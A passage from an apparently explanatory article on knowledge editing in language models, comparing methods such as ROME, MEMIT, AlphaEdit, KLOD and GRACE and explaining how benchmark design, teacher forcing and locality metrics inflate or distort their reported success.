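| $\lambda=150$ | 87.1 | 74.1 |

The usual score barely changes, even though $\lambda$ varies by a factor of 10,000. At the usual setting, the most probable next token changed for 23 per cent of the prompts. The new measure is better at finding changes than at showing which of them matter. It covers only the first token of an answer, and some changes are harmless because an answer can begin with a different word and have the same meaning.

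Tests that use an answer key can also mislead, because the model may not give the expected answers even before the edit. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the expected answer to only about a third of 2,000 zsRE locality questions. MEMIT edits raised the "locality" score, which measures matches with the key's tokens, from 38.5 per cent to 43.4 per cent, although the most probable next token stayed the same for only 43.6 per cent of the questions.

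Comparing the edited model with the original, as *LOKI* (2026) does, avoids this problem. But many locality scores, including the one in *MuEdit* (2026), still depend only on the model's top answer.

AlphaEdit protects whole directions instead of adding a penalty. It allows only changes that have almost no effect on the keys of ordinary text. In the earlier toy example for ROME, ordinary words had the key $(1,0)$ and the Eiffel Tower had $(1,1)$. If AlphaEdit protects the first direction completely, only the second weight can change, so a push of 5 towards "Rome" requires the weights $(0,5)$. The table compares this with ROME's solution and adds an invented key for an obscure lighthouse.

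| Subject | Key | Push with ROME's weights, (1, 4) | Push with the first direction protected, (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| An ordinary word | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Louvre | (1, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1 |
| An obscure lighthouse | (0.2, 1) | 4.2 | 5 |

With protection, the edit affects the Louvre less but moves the lighthouse to Rome as firmly as the tower, because ordinary text rarely uses the lighthouse's direction. In a real model, the protection is also only approximate. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit scored 87.2 per cent on the usual CounterFact test, close to MEMIT's 87.7, but left the most probable next token unchanged less often, at 71.2 per cent compared with 76.8.

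### KLOD's penalty on changed probabilities

KLOD, which Jeong and colleagues published in August 2026, puts the penalty on the model's output. For a one-token target, its loss is

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big\}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(r_0\,\|\,r)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the target. The first term becomes zero once $p$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85, so training stops raising the target's probability. The distribution $q$ covers all the other tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, and $r$ stands for the model's predictions within the prompt. The subscript 0 marks quantities from the original model.

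In the toy example with three tokens, Paris has 98.2 per cent of the probability not assigned to Rome, and London has 1.8 per cent. Raising Rome's logit does not change these shares, so the second KL divergence, between $q_0$ and $q$, is zero. Lowering Paris's logit from 6 to 1 changes the shares to 26.9 and 73.1 per cent, and the divergence is about 1.2. KLOD therefore favours raising Rome's logit. But that edit also keeps Paris as the runner-up, with a probability of about 0.147 when Rome reaches 0.85.

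The term that preserves $q$ accounts for most of KLOD's lead over LocFT-BF in locality after 3,000 CounterFact edits. Removing it lowered KLOD's locality from 44.75 to 9.15 per cent, whereas removing the term for the prompt lowered it only to 41.30 per cent.

The gain came with lower accuracy on rewordings. KLOD answered 47.4 per cent of them correctly, compared with 55.8 per cent for LocFT-BF. Raising $\alpha$ almost to 1 increased KLOD's accuracy to 62.4 per cent but reduced its locality to 19.5. The user has to choose between these results, and the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't specify how to balance accuracy on rewordings against locality.

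KLOD's penalties cover only the texts of the edit requests, so the loss doesn't include a question about the Louvre unless someone also edits a fact about the Louvre. This may be one reason more than half of the answers in the locality test still changed.

A sample can also preserve too much. Wikipedia has many sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris or France, and a penalty that keeps the model's old predictions on these sentences fixed works against the edit. The user would have to remove them from the sample, which requires deciding what follows from the edit. Choosing a deduction anchor raises the same problem.

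### A test that supplies part of the answer

The test prompts also specify the edit, because they determine which edited models count as successful. They can have the same gaps as the request, or reveal part of the answer.

Teacher forcing gives away part of the answer, and this can inflate the score even more for a long name than for "Rome, Italy". Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" when asked where the engineer Watts Humphrey works. The edit fails, and the model still answers "Stanford University". If each word is one token, a test with teacher forcing goes like this:

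| Text given to the model | Its most probable next word | Correct word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Stanford | Massachusetts | No |
| The question, then "Massachusetts" | Institute | Institute | Yes |
| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute" | of | of | Yes |
| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute of" | Technology | Technology | Yes |

The failed edit scores 75 per cent. Anyone who knows the university's name could fill in the last three words without having heard of Humphrey. The answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" would score 75 per cent even without teacher forcing, because three of the four words match.

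*The Mirage of Model Editing* measures how much such choices inflate the scores. It introduces QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three datasets for testing ordinary question answering. The researchers edited a model only on questions it had answered wrongly. They then asked each question again, preceded by instructions, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer.

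On Llama-2-7B-Chat, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of the errors, while earlier studies reported success rates of about 96 per cent. Harder questions explain little of this gap. Averaged over three models, scores fell from 95.6 per cent on the usual test to 38.9 per cent on the new one for QAEdit edits, and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent for CounterFact edits.

The researchers also changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, GRACE stores edits outside the original weights, and WISE writes them into an added memory.

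| Test | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual test, with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge replaces word matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting the model finish its answer lowers it by about 23. Making these changes in a different order could split the total drop differently. In one case, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. The target in the edit request ended with the name and didn't specify what should come next, and the usual test cut the answer off at the same point.

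The results got much worse when edits accumulated. After 1,000 successive edits, FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent on the new test, and no other method exceeded 20 per cent on any model.

Testing has since improved somewhat. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports locality both with and without teacher forcing, and Jeong and colleagues also report results for KLOD without it.

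### Prompts where the new answer is wrong

Like the request, the usual tests of edit success also leave out cases where the new object is the wrong answer, so a model that outputs "English" whenever Danielle Darrieux comes up passes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added prompts where the new object is wrong. They used nine locate-then-edit methods to make 2,000 edits from each of four collections.

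Some of their edits assert a fact and others deny it. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered with exactly the new object after MEMIT edits. WikiCounterfact is another collection of false facts.

| Edit | Test prompt | Does "English" fit the edit? | CounterFact | zsRE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is | Yes | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
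| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not | No | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not | Yes | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is | No | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 |

The last row shows that, with CounterFact, training the model to deny a claim, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, usually made it assert that claim. MEMIT searches for a value that makes "English" likely after "is not" and ties it to Darrieux's name. The same value also makes "English" likely after "is".

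The second row is harder to interpret. People usually deny things that someone might believe, so an unedited model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" might also complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Paris". Testing an unedited model on facts it completes correctly would show how much of the 69.4 per cent comes from editing, but the main results don't include this comparison. Liu and colleagues also describe all nine methods as collapsing on all four collections, but the scores in this row were only 4.2 to 8.2 per cent on WikiCounterfact.

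They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts that link the subject to the new object, which fits the way ROME and MEMIT work. They also conclude that the reported success of editing is largely an illusion. That goes too far, because edited models in Ye and colleagues' 2026 chat tests often drew correct inferences from the new fact.

Liu and colleagues also had models classify the new statements as true or false. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new object in 93.4 per cent of cases but labelled only 37.3 per cent of the new statements true. This check is useful because the edit request doesn't contain the right answer, "true". But that answer was always right, so a model that labelled every statement true would score 100 per cent. Including the old statements, which should now be labelled false, would fix this.

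### False facts and real errors

Most editing benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, but most users want to correct errors. Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that these benchmarks therefore don't measure how well editing works for its main purpose.

The evidence that corrections are harder is fairly weak. In the 2021 study, Hase and colleagues succeeded in 94.5 per cent of edits that changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in 97.4 per cent of edits that changed an answer to another the model already considered likely. The three-point difference may have more to do with how likely the new answer was than with whether it was true. CounterFact is built from false answers that the model considers unlikely, so the comparison doesn't show that CounterFact is easier than correcting errors.

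A model's errors are often less stable than its knowledge. When the models in the 2021 study answered a zsRE question correctly, they gave matching answers to 91.8 per cent of its rewordings, compared with 61.4 per cent when they answered wrongly. A model that wrongly places a museum in Lyon may answer "Marseille" when the question is reworded, so there may be no single false belief to replace.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces HalluEditBench, which is built from hallucinations (false statements that a model generates as if they were fact) confirmed in each model before editing. On three other common datasets, Llama-2-7B scored between 37 and 61 per cent before any edit, so part of a high score afterwards might not come from editing.

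They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata and removed those with several possible objects. They turned the rest into questions for three models and kept the ones each model got wrong, which gave more than 12,000 errors per model. They then used seven methods to correct about 2,000 of each model's errors. Every model therefore scored zero on those questions before editing.

FT-M, which had scored almost 100 per cent on the older collections, corrected only about 60 per cent of the errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GRACE and putting the correct fact in the prompt did best. But models edited with GRACE scored lower than the unedited models on other forms of the question, such as rewordings and yes-or-no questions.

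GRACE was also the worst method in QAEdit, where it corrected 1.2 per cent of the errors. The wording of the tests probably explains much of the contrast with HalluEditBench, which repeats the question from the edit exactly. QAEdit puts instructions before the question, and this sharply reduced GRACE's score even with teacher forcing.

Huang and colleagues tested locality by asking about other facts with the same subject. If an edit corrects who OpenAI's chief scientist is, the answer about its chief executive should stay the same. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fewer than 40 per cent of these answers were preserved by every method except FT-M and putting the fact in the prompt. This agrees with the damage that EVOKE found for counterfactual edits.

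When the corrected answers were disputed for up to ten turns, edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but every method did poorly in Llama-2-7B.

These errors still don't represent everything a user might want to correct. The benchmark leaves out triples with several objects, such as Tom Hanks's occupations. It also mixes outdated answers, which require an update, with answers that were never true, which require a revision. OpenAI's former chief scientist did hold that job, so a good edit should keep the old fact as a fact about the past.

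Hase and colleagues point out that a test of error correction has to specify which errors it covers and which models are expected to make them. As models improve, their remaining errors involve harder questions, and experts are needed to write the answers and work out the consequences. Researchers could use events from after a model's training data ends, but learning about a new event may differ from correcting an old misunderstanding. They could also train errors into a model and then remove them, but the results might depend on how they introduced the errors.

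### Checking an edit

A user can check an edit in four steps:

1. Before editing, ask the model each test question in several wordings and save the answers.
2. Decide which questions the request leaves open, such as whether the tower was ever in Paris. For these, accept "I don't know" or any set of answers that fits a single history.
3. After editing, ask the questions in the format that users will see, and let the model finish its answers. Ask the unrelated questions a second time after a sentence about the tower.
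4. Give the unedited model the new fact in its prompt and ask the same questions. If it fails too, it may lack some other knowledge that the question needs.

The table suggests questions for each form of request.

| Form of the request | What to ask outside it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and target | A reworded question; whether it is true that the tower is in Paris | "Rome" appears only after the original wording, or the model also accepts Paris |
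| Triple | Who built the tower; which iron tower stands in Rome | "Rome" is the answer to questions about the builder, or the reversed question brings no mention of the tower |
| Paraphrase set | A name or language that the set doesn't include; where the tower was built | "The Iron Lady" is still in Paris, or the model treats "built in" as another wording of "is in" |
| List of consequences | Which metro line to take to the tower | The model places the tower in Italy but recommends the Paris metro |
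| Event or passage | One short question about a detail; one question that the text doesn't answer | The model recites the whole text, or invents a price for the move |
| Set of documents | A three-day tour of Paris; help with an unrelated story; whether people invented for the documents are real | The tour includes the tower, the story mentions its move, or the model treats the invented people as real |
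| Prompts to leave alone | The location of a little-known Paris museum that isn't on the list | The Louvre stays in Paris, but the museum moves to Rome |
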